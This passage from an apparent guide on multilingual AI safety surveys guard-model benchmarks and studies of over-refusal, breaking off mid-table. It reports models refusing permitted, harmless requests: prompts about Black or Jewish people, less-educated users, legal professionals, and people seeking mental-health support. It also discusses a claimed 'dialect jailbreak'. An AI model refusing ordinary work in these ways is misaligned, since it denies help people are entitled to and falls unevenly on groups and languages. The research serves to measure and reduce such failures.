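A classifier that works on the original text avoids translating each message, but most such classifiers learned from translations. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built the training data for *PolyGuard* from an English collection of requests and answers. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labelled the English examples, and a third model settled disagreements. The researchers then translated the examples into 16 languages and kept the English labels. They also added about 430,000 real conversations with chatbots, labelled by GPT-4o. The full set has 1.91 million examples, roughly three-quarters of them translated.

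Copying labels works only if a translated request is as harmful as the original. Human checkers looked at 50 examples per language, and their majority verdicts on the originals and the translations agreed almost perfectly (0.94, where 1 is complete agreement). Individual checkers agreed with one another much less (0.46). Translation therefore seems to have preserved the labels, but the labels are open to dispute. Translation also doesn't add harms that were missing from the English collection.

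PolyGuard comes in sizes from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. On the project's own test, the 7-billion version had an F1 of 87.1% for detecting harmful requests and the smallest had 83.8%, against 68.0% for Llama Guard 3. A developer short of computing power therefore loses little by choosing the smallest version, at least on data like PolyGuard's own. Results varied more on other tests. On MultiJail, the 7-billion version's F1 fell from 93.9% in English to 86.4% in other languages, and on XSafety it fell from 72.1% to 35.3%.

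Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, officially covers 119 languages and comes in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One version labels a complete text safe, controversial or unsafe. Developers can set a crude threshold by choosing strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts them as safe. Another version checks an answer as the chatbot writes it, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) measures this version's delay in tokens.

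*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a rival system, reports F1 scores for several filters on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic and harmless prompts. One of them, WildGuard, was designed for English.

| Filter | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Other languages, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9% | 17.3% | 41.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 46.6% | 50.7% | 46.0% |
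| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 92.1% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 83.9% |

A buyer who tested only in English would have picked WildGuard, while one who looked only for similar performance across languages might have picked Llama Guard 3, which performs about equally poorly in all of them.

Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to make translated training data less American. They used a language model to find the quarter of an English dataset that depended on a particular culture and rewrite it for each target culture, for instance by replacing a Social Security card with India's Aadhaar card. After translating the data, they translated each example back into English and kept it only if its safety label was unchanged. This check would have caught the lock example, but it also discards good translations when the error comes from translating back into English.

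Rewriting text to suit different cultures raised the average F1 across eight tests from 81.7% to 82.8%. The finished filter, which also trained on synthetic attacks and filtered data, reached 84.2%, about a point above PolyGuard. No human annotators took part, and the researchers admit that some of the rewriting was superficial or left the text unchanged. The modest gain therefore can't reliably show how much native speakers could add.

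The same study varied the number of training languages and tested each version in 17 languages. Increasing the number from two to four raised F1 for prompts from 79.1% to 84.3%, while increasing it from four to twelve added only about one percentage point. If most of the benefit comes from the first few languages, a developer could save a great deal of work by choosing them well.

### Training on languages that represent clusters

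Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, set out to cover 100 languages by training on 13. They started with XLM-RoBERTa, an open model that had already learned from text in those 100 languages, and worked in four steps:

1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into every language and recorded how XLM-RoBERTa represented them.
2. They averaged the representations for each language, which gave one point per language, and grouped nearby points into eight clusters.
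3. They chose one or two languages with plenty of data from each cluster.
4. They translated an English safety dataset of about 30,000 examples into the chosen languages and trained the classifier on all of them.

Hausa is in a cluster with Amharic, Somali and Oromo, and the training language for that cluster is Swahili. The published clusters do not include Yoruba or Igbo, so a Nigerian service could not assume the filter would work in either.

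The larger version has about 0.5 billion parameters, and Bansal and Mishra report that it runs more than ten times as fast as large filters. Its average F1 over six tests was 86.3% in English, 83.9% in Hausa and 86.3% in Javanese. Icelandic scored lowest of the 11 low-resource languages tested, at 82.6%. Only the smaller version is publicly available.

These scores barely measure false positives. Four of the six tests contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Another, JBB-Behaviors, has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the same filter would score 66.7% on it. On that test, CREST scored 78.1% in English, 71.5% in Hausa and 68.6% in Thai. The non-English tests were also machine-translated, like the training data, which probably inflates CREST's scores.

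CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of questions about local cultural harms. Every question in the set is harmful, so F1 converts directly into a miss rate. CREST's F1 of 56.8% means it missed about 60% of them, while the 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard missed about 39%. CREST handled mixed-language requests better, with an F1 of 92.5% on a code-switching test, but that test also contains only harmful requests.

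Bansal and Mishra tested the clusters themselves by training classifiers on Hindi, Chinese or both.

| Training language | F1 in six Indic languages | F1 in six East and South-East Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Chinese | 82.7% | 85.8% |
| Both | 87.6% | 87.4% |

Adding a language from the same cluster helped more each time, though by less than a point in the East and South-East Asian group. Adding one from the other cluster also helped both groups, which supports choosing varied languages. But the study did not compare its 13 languages with 13 chosen at random, so the clustering may contribute less than the variety. Training directly on a small language mattered surprisingly little. A classifier trained on Hindi scored 83.9% in Assamese, against 84.7% for one trained on Assamese, though both figures come from translated tests.

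### Giving the filter a written policy

The three designs above fix their categories during training. A policy-reading filter receives the rules with each message, so a developer can change them without retraining. This helps cover harms that standard categories miss. For example, advising a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy could expose them to arrest, even though the advice looks harmless.

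*UbuntuGuard* compared both kinds of filter in ten African languages, using conversations in which a chatbot either follows or breaks a specific policy. The F1 scores below also cover DeepSeek 3.1, a general-purpose model tested on the same task.

| Filter | All in English | African conversation, English policy | African conversation and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B, fixed categories | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
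| Qwen3Guard 8B, fixed categories | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| CultureGuard 8B, fixed categories | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, reads policy | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, reads policy | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reads policy | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

The test favours filters that read a policy, since the other filters' fixed categories do not match the rules that the conversations break. Even so, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open filter from OpenAI, fell from 81.5% with an English policy to 52.0% when the policy was in an African language too. All the policy readers in this table did better with the English policy. Bad translation may be part of the reason. Google Translate produced the local policies, and the researchers kept only 98 of 388 Igbo test items after quality checks. A policy written by a Hausa speaker might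 work better than a translated one, but *UbuntuGuard* did not test that.

Mozilla.ai looked more closely at the effect of the policy's language in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. The researchers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, and translated each one into Farsi. Three chatbots answered all 60 versions. Three policy-reading filters then judged each of the 180 answers twice, once against an English policy and once against the same policy in Farsi. One of the researchers, a Farsi speaker with experience of refugee issues, also scored the answers.

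| Filter | Compared with the human scores | Verdicts that changed with the policy's language |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0.4 to 1.2 points more lenient | 0–3% |
| Glider | 0.5 to 1.8 points stricter | 36–53% |
| GPT-5 nano | Flagged 29 answers with the English policy and 20 with the Farsi one; the human flagged 7 | 10–21% |

FlowJudge and Glider scored answers on five-point scales, where a change means a difference of at least two points. GPT-5 nano passed or failed each answer. The ranges cover the three chatbots.

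FlowJudge looks the most consistent, but this tells us little because it gave nearly every answer a high score. Compared with the human annotator, it was also about twice as lenient towards Farsi answers as towards English ones. GPT-5 nano made errors in English too. With the English policy, it rejected 11 of 30 English answers from one chatbot, all of which the annotator had passed. The annotator found only seven violations in total, so the test shows more about false positives than about misses, and one person's judgement is a weak standard for measuring either.

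The filters' written explanations were also unreliable. One from Glider described the misuse of names that did not appear in the answer. One from FlowJudge wrongly described a different answer as discouraging medical help. Made-up claims like these were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. Explanations also described legal deadlines as correct when the filters had no way to check them. Reviewers who rely on these explanations to handle appeals could therefore uphold a wrongful block.

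Running these filters takes time and memory, and the team had the resources to repeat runs only for GPT-5 nano. A developer can reduce the computation needed by sending only doubtful messages to a policy reader. *BabelSafe* (2026) offers two filters suited to this. The smaller has 1.5 billion parameters and returns only "safe" or "unsafe", while the larger has 7 billion, applies custom rules and explains its decisions. This works only if the small filter's scores are good enough in each language to identify the doubtful messages.

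### Five open systems in eleven languages

Developers need to see both kinds of error on the same cases in each language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports these results for a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard and the 7-billion version of PolyGuard. All three authors work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that builds systems for detecting harmful behaviour online. They did not test Tuteliq's products, but the company stands to gain if buyers accept their argument that existing filters classify messages by their wording instead of by what the messages do.

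The test cases came from HateCheck and its multilingual version, where native-speaking experts wrote or checked the statements. For each language, the study used 138 to 145 hateful statements without slurs or open insults, and 882 to 973 harmless ones that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The three guard models judged all the hateful statements and at least 418 harmless ones per language. The Hindi statements were in Latin script, which people often use to type Hindi online.

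| System | Harmless flagged: nine languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi | Hateful missed: nine languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 14–53% | 4% | 0% | 54–85% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 39–62% | 44% | 58% | 19–54% | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 40–50% | 43% | 23% | 15–42% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 23–31% | 29% | 20% | 9–24% | 63% | 77% |
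| PolyGuard 7B | 59–65% | 69% | 57% | 1–6% | 16% | 40% |

The nine languages are English, Mandarin, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German, Portuguese, French and Polish. Four of the five systems flag little romanised Hindi because they recognise so little of it, so a report that gave only false positives would make it look like the language they handle best. In Arabic, PolyGuard flags more harmless statements than in any other language and also misses more hate than in any language except Hindi.

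The AUCs show how much a different threshold could help. The bottom row gives the accuracy of individual native speakers, averaged over hateful and harmless statements. For yes-or-no decisions, this measure is comparable with AUC. The keyword list's row also uses it, because the list gives no scores to rank.

| System | Nine languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.43–0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
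| Toxicity classifier | 0.52–0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.59–0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.77–0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.77–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.70–0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Across the nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger filters. In Arabic it rose by only 0.04, and in romanised Hindi it did not rise at all. No threshold will make a filter with an AUC of 0.54 work well. PolyGuard was trained on both Arabic and Hindi, so a filter's listed support for a language does not guarantee that it works well in that language, particularly when the text is in a different script. The toxicity classifier had the highest AUC on romanised Hindi, and a developer serving those users might reasonably keep it alongside a newer filter.

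In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and three systems in French, where the standard was low because the native speakers had called 55% of the harmless statements hateful.

The test used the three guard models outside their intended task. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are built to check requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, but here they were given hateful or harmless statements as if they were requests. PolyGuard's false-positive rate of about 60% therefore does not predict how many ordinary questions it would block. The weak ranking in Arabic is harder to dismiss, because the task was the same in every language and native speakers could do it. However, the statements were not translations of one another, so some languages may have had harder cases. None of the eleven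 languages is low-resource, so Hausa remains untested.

### What happens when layers fail together

A weak filter does the most damage in languages where the model also refuses less reliably. Suppose that in English the model answers 2% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10% of those, so 0.2% get through. If in another language the model answers 20% and the filter misses 60% of those, 12% get through. That is sixty times the English rate, because the model answers ten times as many harmful requests and the filter misses six times the share. These figures are invented, as are those for harmless requests below.

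| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the model answers | 2% | 20% |
| Harmful requests the filter misses | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful requests that pass both, if failures are independent | 0.2% | 12% |
| Harmful requests that pass both, in the worst case | 2% | 20% |
| Harmless requests the model refuses | 2% | 8% |
| Harmless requests the filter flags | 3% | 15% |
| Harmless requests stopped by either, if errors are independent | 4.9% | 21.8% |

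The last row is the product of the shares that get past each layer. In the second language, the model doesn't refuse 92% of harmless requests, and the filter lets 85% of those through. That leaves 78.2%, so more than one in five goes unanswered. People who write in this language get less help with ordinary questions and less protection from harmful answers.

In the worst case, the filter misses every harmful request that the model answers, so it adds no protection even though it catches 90% of harmful English requests in a separate test. Overlapping errors on harmless requests matter less, because a question that both layers would block is still only one wrong refusal.

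Assuming that layers are independent is too optimistic for most multilingual systems, because the layers often share training material. CREST and CultureGuard both derive from the same English dataset, Aegis 2.0. Joshi and colleagues used PolyGuard to help decide which rewritten examples to keep, and some of PolyGuard's own labels came from Llama Guard 3. *UbuntuGuard* reports that none of the filters it tested had been trained on African-language conversations labelled against a policy. A company that bought two of these filters could therefore find much the same blind spots in both, and a chatbot that learned to refuse from translated English examples may share them.

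Developers can measure the overlap by running the filter on the harmful requests that the model answered in each language. In the second language above, the filter stops 40% of all harmful requests. If it stopped only 10% of those the model answered, 18% of all harmful requests would get through instead of 12%. A second filter of a different design may overlap less, such as a classifier that translates the text first, used alongside a multilingual one. Developers should test it the same way, and it will add more false positives.

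## Preventing refusals of harmless requests across dialects and user groups

Wrongful refusals often affect the people a rule is meant to protect. Suppose a company forbids messages that demean gay people. To train a filter, it collects 1,000 messages containing the word "queer", mostly from abuse reports, and annotators correctly label 800 of them as attacks. A filter can classify 80% of these messages correctly by flagging every message that contains the word. If the company then runs that filter on a gay support forum, where only 20 in every 1,000 messages with the word are attacks, it blocks 980 harmless messages along with those 20.

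The rule was reasonable and the labels were accurate, but the filter learned to detect the word instead of the attack. Refusal training can fail in the same way. If most training prompts that mention a group should be refused, the model may learn to refuse any prompt that mentions the group.

### Dialects and reclaimed words

Researchers found this problem in filters before chatbots became popular. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reviews the main studies. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The labels were partly to blame, because annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. In 2022 Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate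 African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would block harmless posts by Black speakers and also fail to protect them from abuse.

HateCheck, the test suite behind the earlier comparison of five open systems, includes harmless sentences in which people use slurs for their own group with pride or affection. The four models that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2021 classified only about 18% to 40% of these correctly. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. The smallest Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, still flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about 65% of the replies that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it.

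Evidence on dialect in recent chatbots is harder to interpret. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The user either stated an identity, such as being a Black man and a sales executive, or gave a one-line instruction in African American English, Singlish or standard English. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white, but it rarely refused when the instruction was in dialect. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect bypasses safety training that reacts to explicit identity words.

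There may be a simpler explanation, because by their own count nearly 98% of Gemma's refusals were soft ones, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt.

| What the user wrote | Soft refusals, out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| Standard English, stating that he is Black | 630 |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

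African American English drew slightly more soft refusals than standard English when the user stated no identity. The personal introduction therefore seems to have raised the rate, and dialect did little to lower it. White and Singaporean introductions together also produced 848 soft refusals. Many of these replies may reflect confusion about an unfinished sentence rather than caution. The gap in soft refusals between the Black and white introductions is still a fault, because the introductions differed by only one word. The study cannot show how Gemma treats actual speakers of these dialects, because the researchers wrote the dialect instructions with a language model's help and left the rest of each prompt in standard English.

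### What zero refusals in Swahili mean

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond to a group's name in the same way in English and Swahili. They combined 50 sentence openings, such as one about what members of a group tend to do, with the names of social groups in nine categories, including race, religion, age and disability. They then used Google Translate to turn the resulting 4,900 English prompts into Swahili. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed each sentence, with randomness turned off so that language was the main variable.

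GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". But each group had 50 prompts, so every rate should be a multiple of 2%. The percentages instead match shares of the 169 refusals (30, 20 and 15 refusals). If so, GPT-5.2 refused 60% of the English prompts about a Black person, and the overall rate of 3.4% hides a severe problem for a few groups.

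GPT-5.2 refused none of the harmless Swahili prompts, but it did not necessarily treat Swahili speakers more fairly. It may have correctly classified each prompt as harmless, or its refusals may depend on English words, in which case it might answer harmful Swahili requests just as readily. Both explanations predict zero refusals of harmless prompts, so researchers would also have to send harmful Swahili requests about the same groups. Zero refusals of harmless prompts would be a good result if GPT-5.2 refused the harmful ones, but would reflect a missing defence if it answered them.

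The completions offer some evidence that GPT-5.2 lacks a defence in Swahili that it has in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them and found stereotypes in 39.2% of GPT-5.2's English completions about race and 51.2% of its Swahili ones. The published statistics imply about 600 race prompts in each language. If the grader counted refusals as free of stereotypes, then about 47% of the English prompts that GPT-5.2 answered produced stereotypes. Refusals would then account for roughly two-thirds of the gap between the languages, which suggests that they sometimes kept stereotypes out of the English completions.

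Zhang and colleagues call Gemini's lack of refusals appropriate, yet 38% of its completions contained stereotypes in both languages, which complicates the claim that the prompts were harmless. When a prompt asks for a generalisation about a group, the completion needs to avoid stereotypes, and counting refusals doesn't measure whether it does. Native speakers also found translation errors throughout the Swahili prompts, including a wrong word for "Sikh". A model cannot react to a group it fails to recognise, but such errors are unlikely to explain why Gemini refused nothing.

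Other tests have not shown that models generally refuse speakers of low-resource languages less often. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused about half of the harmless prompts, apparently because the prompts contained unsafe-looking words, with no clear difference between English and six African languages. Models did give more off-target answers in the African languages. They seem to refuse ordinary questions much less often, so high refusal rates on harmless prompts that look unsafe do not mean that chatbots refuse everyday requests at similar rates. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 medical questions in each of nine languages to four commercial models. GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall.

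### Over-refusal and misses in 21 models

A model that refuses many harmless requests is not necessarily good at refusing harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open models on four English benchmarks. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with a smaller set of toxic prompts:

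| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two errors were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of −0.032. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.40, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Even if the errors are unrelated across models, changing the threshold of any one filter still lowers one error and raises the other. Qwen2.5's low rates show that better training can reduce both errors, at least on this benchmark.

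Raw refusal rates can mislead when researchers compare social groups, because a benchmark may contain more hateful prompts about one group than another. Suppose a model refuses 90% of hateful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about group A are hateful and only 20% of those about group B are, the model will refuse 74% of the first set and 26% of the second. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts:

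adjusted rate = (refusal rate on the group's hateful prompts × overall hateful share) + (refusal rate on its harmless prompts × overall harmless share)

If half of the whole benchmark is hateful, both groups in the example get an adjusted rate of 50%. In the real data, the correction changed rates by up to 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 for Teuken, a European model.

Models still wrongly refused prompts about some groups far more often than prompts about others. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements about social groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% overall. In one case, Llama 3 8B declined to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, because the reply might seem discriminatory.

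Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than prominent racial and religious groups. Their most striking example is Airavata, an Indian model that gave unsafe answers to 9% of hateful prompts about mental disability. The evidence is much weaker for better-defended models. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe answers ranged from 0.04% for prompts about Muslims to 0.20% for prompts about women. Changing the grader had a larger effect, raising the model's overall rate from 0.11% to 1.12%.

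Changing only the group named in a harmful request gives clearer evidence of uneven protection. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 malicious templates and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim, and Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model. The models refused less often when the target was American, French or Taoist. These models date from 2024, but the test is still useful because a model that recognises a demeaning act should refuse it whoever the target is.

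### When users describe themselves

People often tell a chatbot who they are, and memory features can carry those details into later conversations. The clearest evidence on how a user's education and English fluency affect refusals comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less-educated user who spoke English as a second language, compared with 3.61% without a biography. It sometimes said that a question was outside the user's life experience, although it answered the same question for others. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed little difference in refusals. Language models wrote most of the biographies, and some were caricatures,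 so real users might see smaller effects.

A user's details can also change the content of an answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put political survey questions to ten models, with user biographies that varied ideology, race, gender, age and education. Answers shifted towards the user's stated ideology, whether liberal or conservative, and ideology affected them considerably more than race, gender, age or education did. A test that counts only refusals would miss this unequal treatment.

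Measured differences in refusal rates by nationality are small. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on English requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The system prompt gave the user's country, and the request gave the affected party's nationality. Swapping the American and Chinese sides changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. But the swap changes both countries at once, so it can hide a bias against users from one of them. Estimating the two effects separately showed that models refused more often if either the user or the affected party came from China or a country aligned with it.

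Even details about a user's profession can cause refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers to keep cases confidential. On harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and crime, stating a legal role made refusals 2 to 20 times as common in three of the four models. The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, with and without an introduction from a supreme court's legal counsel.

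| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.8% → 69.0% | 1.4% → 3.9% | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| French | 12.5% → 23.4% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| German | 25.6% → 28.5% | 0.8% → 2.5% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

With the introduction, Gemma 4 refused more often on the artificial prompts but not on the real judgments. The introduction barely affected Qwen3 on either. A court could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing another model, provided it also checked how well that model refused harmful requests. Kucherenko and colleagues do not know why the introduction has this effect. Models may have learned to refuse more often even when users truthfully claim authority, because false claims of authority are common in adversarial training data.

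### Refusals during mental-health support

A refusal can harm someone in distress. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of these 53 participants. Thirteen of the users had experienced refusals. One told a chatbot that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and it replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt patronised and began to worry about how the company might use what he had said. Another user asked about using a prayer in a ritual, and the chatbot answered that it could not break curses.

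Generic advice also caused problems. A disabled user found suggestions to go for a walk insensitive and sometimes distressing. She also avoided 988, the American crisis line, because a call can bring the police to a person's home. One professional warned that a depressed person might take a refusal as proof that even the AI didn't want to help.

The professionals still judged refusals more favourably than users did. On a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, their average rating was 4.07, while the users' was 3.64. Several professionals thought that the risk of a bad answer in a crisis outweighed the risk that a user would feel abandoned. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. A user's distress therefore does not prove that a refusal was a mistake. The study was small and confined to the United States, and its scenarios came largely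 from online complaints, so it is better evidence of how refusals hurt people than of how often they do.

### Judging wording or judging function

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* traces both false positives and misses to systems judging a message by its wording instead of what it does. Its example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which an unknown adult might send to a 13-year-old to isolate the child, or an older sibling might send about a surprise present. A system that sees only the words must score both the same, so it will either wrongly flag the sibling's message or miss the adult's.

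The argument may also apply to other languages, because requests for secrecy, demands for money and attempts to cut someone off from friends occur everywhere, even though the words differ. A system that learned to recognise these acts might need less retraining for each language and stop penalising harmless dialect.

Some evidence fits this account well. In the five-system comparison, a larger English keyword list reduced the share of hate missed from 60.7% to 45.7% but raised the share of harmless statements flagged from 52.7% to 70.2%. Much of the hate that the original list caught contained a group's name, and those names also caused false positives. GPT-5.2's English refusals and the uneven protection that Khorramrouz and Levy found also suggest that models react to group names.

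This evidence does not establish that false positives and misses have a single cause, because studies of false positives mainly cover dialects of English, while studies of misses mainly cover low-resource languages. PolyGuard's results in Arabic are one of the few cases where the same language did worse than most on both errors. Misses can also occur simply because a model barely understands the language. If it cannot tell what an Amharic message does, teaching it to judge messages by their function would not remove the need for Amharic data.

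Nobody has yet shown that a system designed around function would do better. The paper tests only existing systems and reports no known public dataset with suitable pairs for grooming, coercion or scams. The grooming research it relies on is almost entirely in English and draws largely on chats between offenders and adults posing as children. Deciding what a message does also takes cultural judgement, so annotators could bring the same prejudices to the new labels.

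Judging a message by its function also reduces privacy. To distinguish the sibling from the stranger, a system needs data on who sent the message, who received it and what they had said before. A chatbot company already processes its users' conversations, but it might need to keep them longer or link them to a verified identity. A messaging service would have to analyse private chats between people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. If the service did this only for groups that its ordinary filter understood poorly, those groups would get fairer decisions but also more surveillance.

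### Remedies and how they can raise misses

**Contrast pairs.** Training on harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, as Neuwinger and colleagues did, keeps the shared words from predicting the label. A related method uses pairs of prompts with the same meaning that differ in dialect or in the group they name. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard American English. After fine-tuning for fairness across such pairs, the rates were 5.46% and 2.85%. Refusals fell sharply for both dialects, but the rate for African American English was now almost twice the rate for standard American English.

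The study asked for trait scores, and refusing to score someone's character from their dialect may be sensible, so fewer refusals are not necessarily better in this case. Training can also teach a model to help with harmful requests if nearly every example in a dialect ends in a helpful answer. Wrong labels, like those that speakers disputed among Neuwinger and colleagues' harmless examples, add to this risk. Developers should therefore include harmful requests in the same dialect in the training data and measure the miss rate on new ones after training.

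A model that is unsure about a request can give a partial answer, limited to what is safe, instead of refusing. It could have given the man who mentioned alcohol a general explanation of how ageing affects tolerance and suggested that he ask a doctor about any medicines he took. But if a model gives partial answers to 100 harmful requests it would previously have refused, and five of them contain usable help, its miss rate on those requests rises from zero to 5%. Someone could also combine several partial answers into a complete one, which a test of single replies would not detect.

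These misses are hard to count because graders disagree most about answers with disclaimers or indirect help. Partial answers can also frustrate users if they conceal a refusal. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred a plain refusal to a vague change of subject because she could at least tell what had happened. A model that gives a partial answer should say which part it is leaving out.

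Users in the mental-health study wanted chatbots to ask what they meant before refusing. The professionals said they assess suicide risk in steps, asking whether someone has a plan, the means to carry it out and a history of attempts. A chatbot could likewise begin with a question and reserve its strongest response for clear danger. But answering questions is also a burden, and a model that questioned Black users more often than white users would repeat the gap in Gemma's soft refusals.

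Kucherenko and colleagues found that true professional details can provoke refusals, but a model that learned to accept such details would also accept them from people who lied. If ten of every 1,000 people who claimed to be defence lawyers were lying to get harmful help, a model that accepted every claim would miss ten more harmful requests. Restricting access to verified users is safer. A court, for example, can limit a system to its staff and describe their work in the system prompt, though it still has to test whether the description makes the model refuse more.

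**Appeals.** A user who can challenge a refusal may get it reversed by someone who knows the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to human reviewers who speak them. But an appeal takes time, and someone in distress may not wait. One person in the mental-health study moved from ChatGPT to Gemini. People who are confident and fluent in the company's main language are also more likely to appeal, so a low number of appeals from a group does not mean the filter works well for that group.

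Explaining refusals would help people decide whether to appeal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites evidence that users view refusals more favourably when they are explained, and suggests that people may take repeated refusals as a sign of incompetence. A detailed explanation can also help a malicious user reword a request, so the company should name the rule involved without describing what triggered the filter.

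Reviewers will also grant some appeals by mistake. If 100 of 1,000 appeals concern harmful requests and reviewers wrongly allow one in ten of those, ten more harmful requests get through. Retraining on successful appeals can make this worse, because users report wrongful refusals but rarely complain when a model gives them the harmful help they wanted. A defence retrained only on those appeals would keep becoming more permissive, so a company should also have reviewers check a random sample of allowed conversations in each language and dialect, and add the harmful requests they find to the training data.

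## Choosing the languages and writing the test prompts

The shopkeeper in Kano needs a defence that works in Hausa. Someone who wants to misuse the same chatbot can write in any language the model can read, including languages that none of the chatbot's customers speak. A tester therefore needs a list of the languages the customers use and a longer list of the languages the model can read.

### Two lists of languages

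Nobody can test all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages in depth, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers in its July 2026 brief. The top tier gets full coverage, and developers choose its languages by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. The middle tier gets basic coverage, and the bottom tier gets a minimum level of safety and research aimed at low-resource languages. The brief concerns weapons and cyberattacks, and it does not specify what the tests in each tier should contain.

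Suppose a health-information chatbot has a million users in and around Nigeria, who write in six languages. Its developer could fill in the tiers like this:

| Tier | Languages and users | Tests |
|---|---|---|
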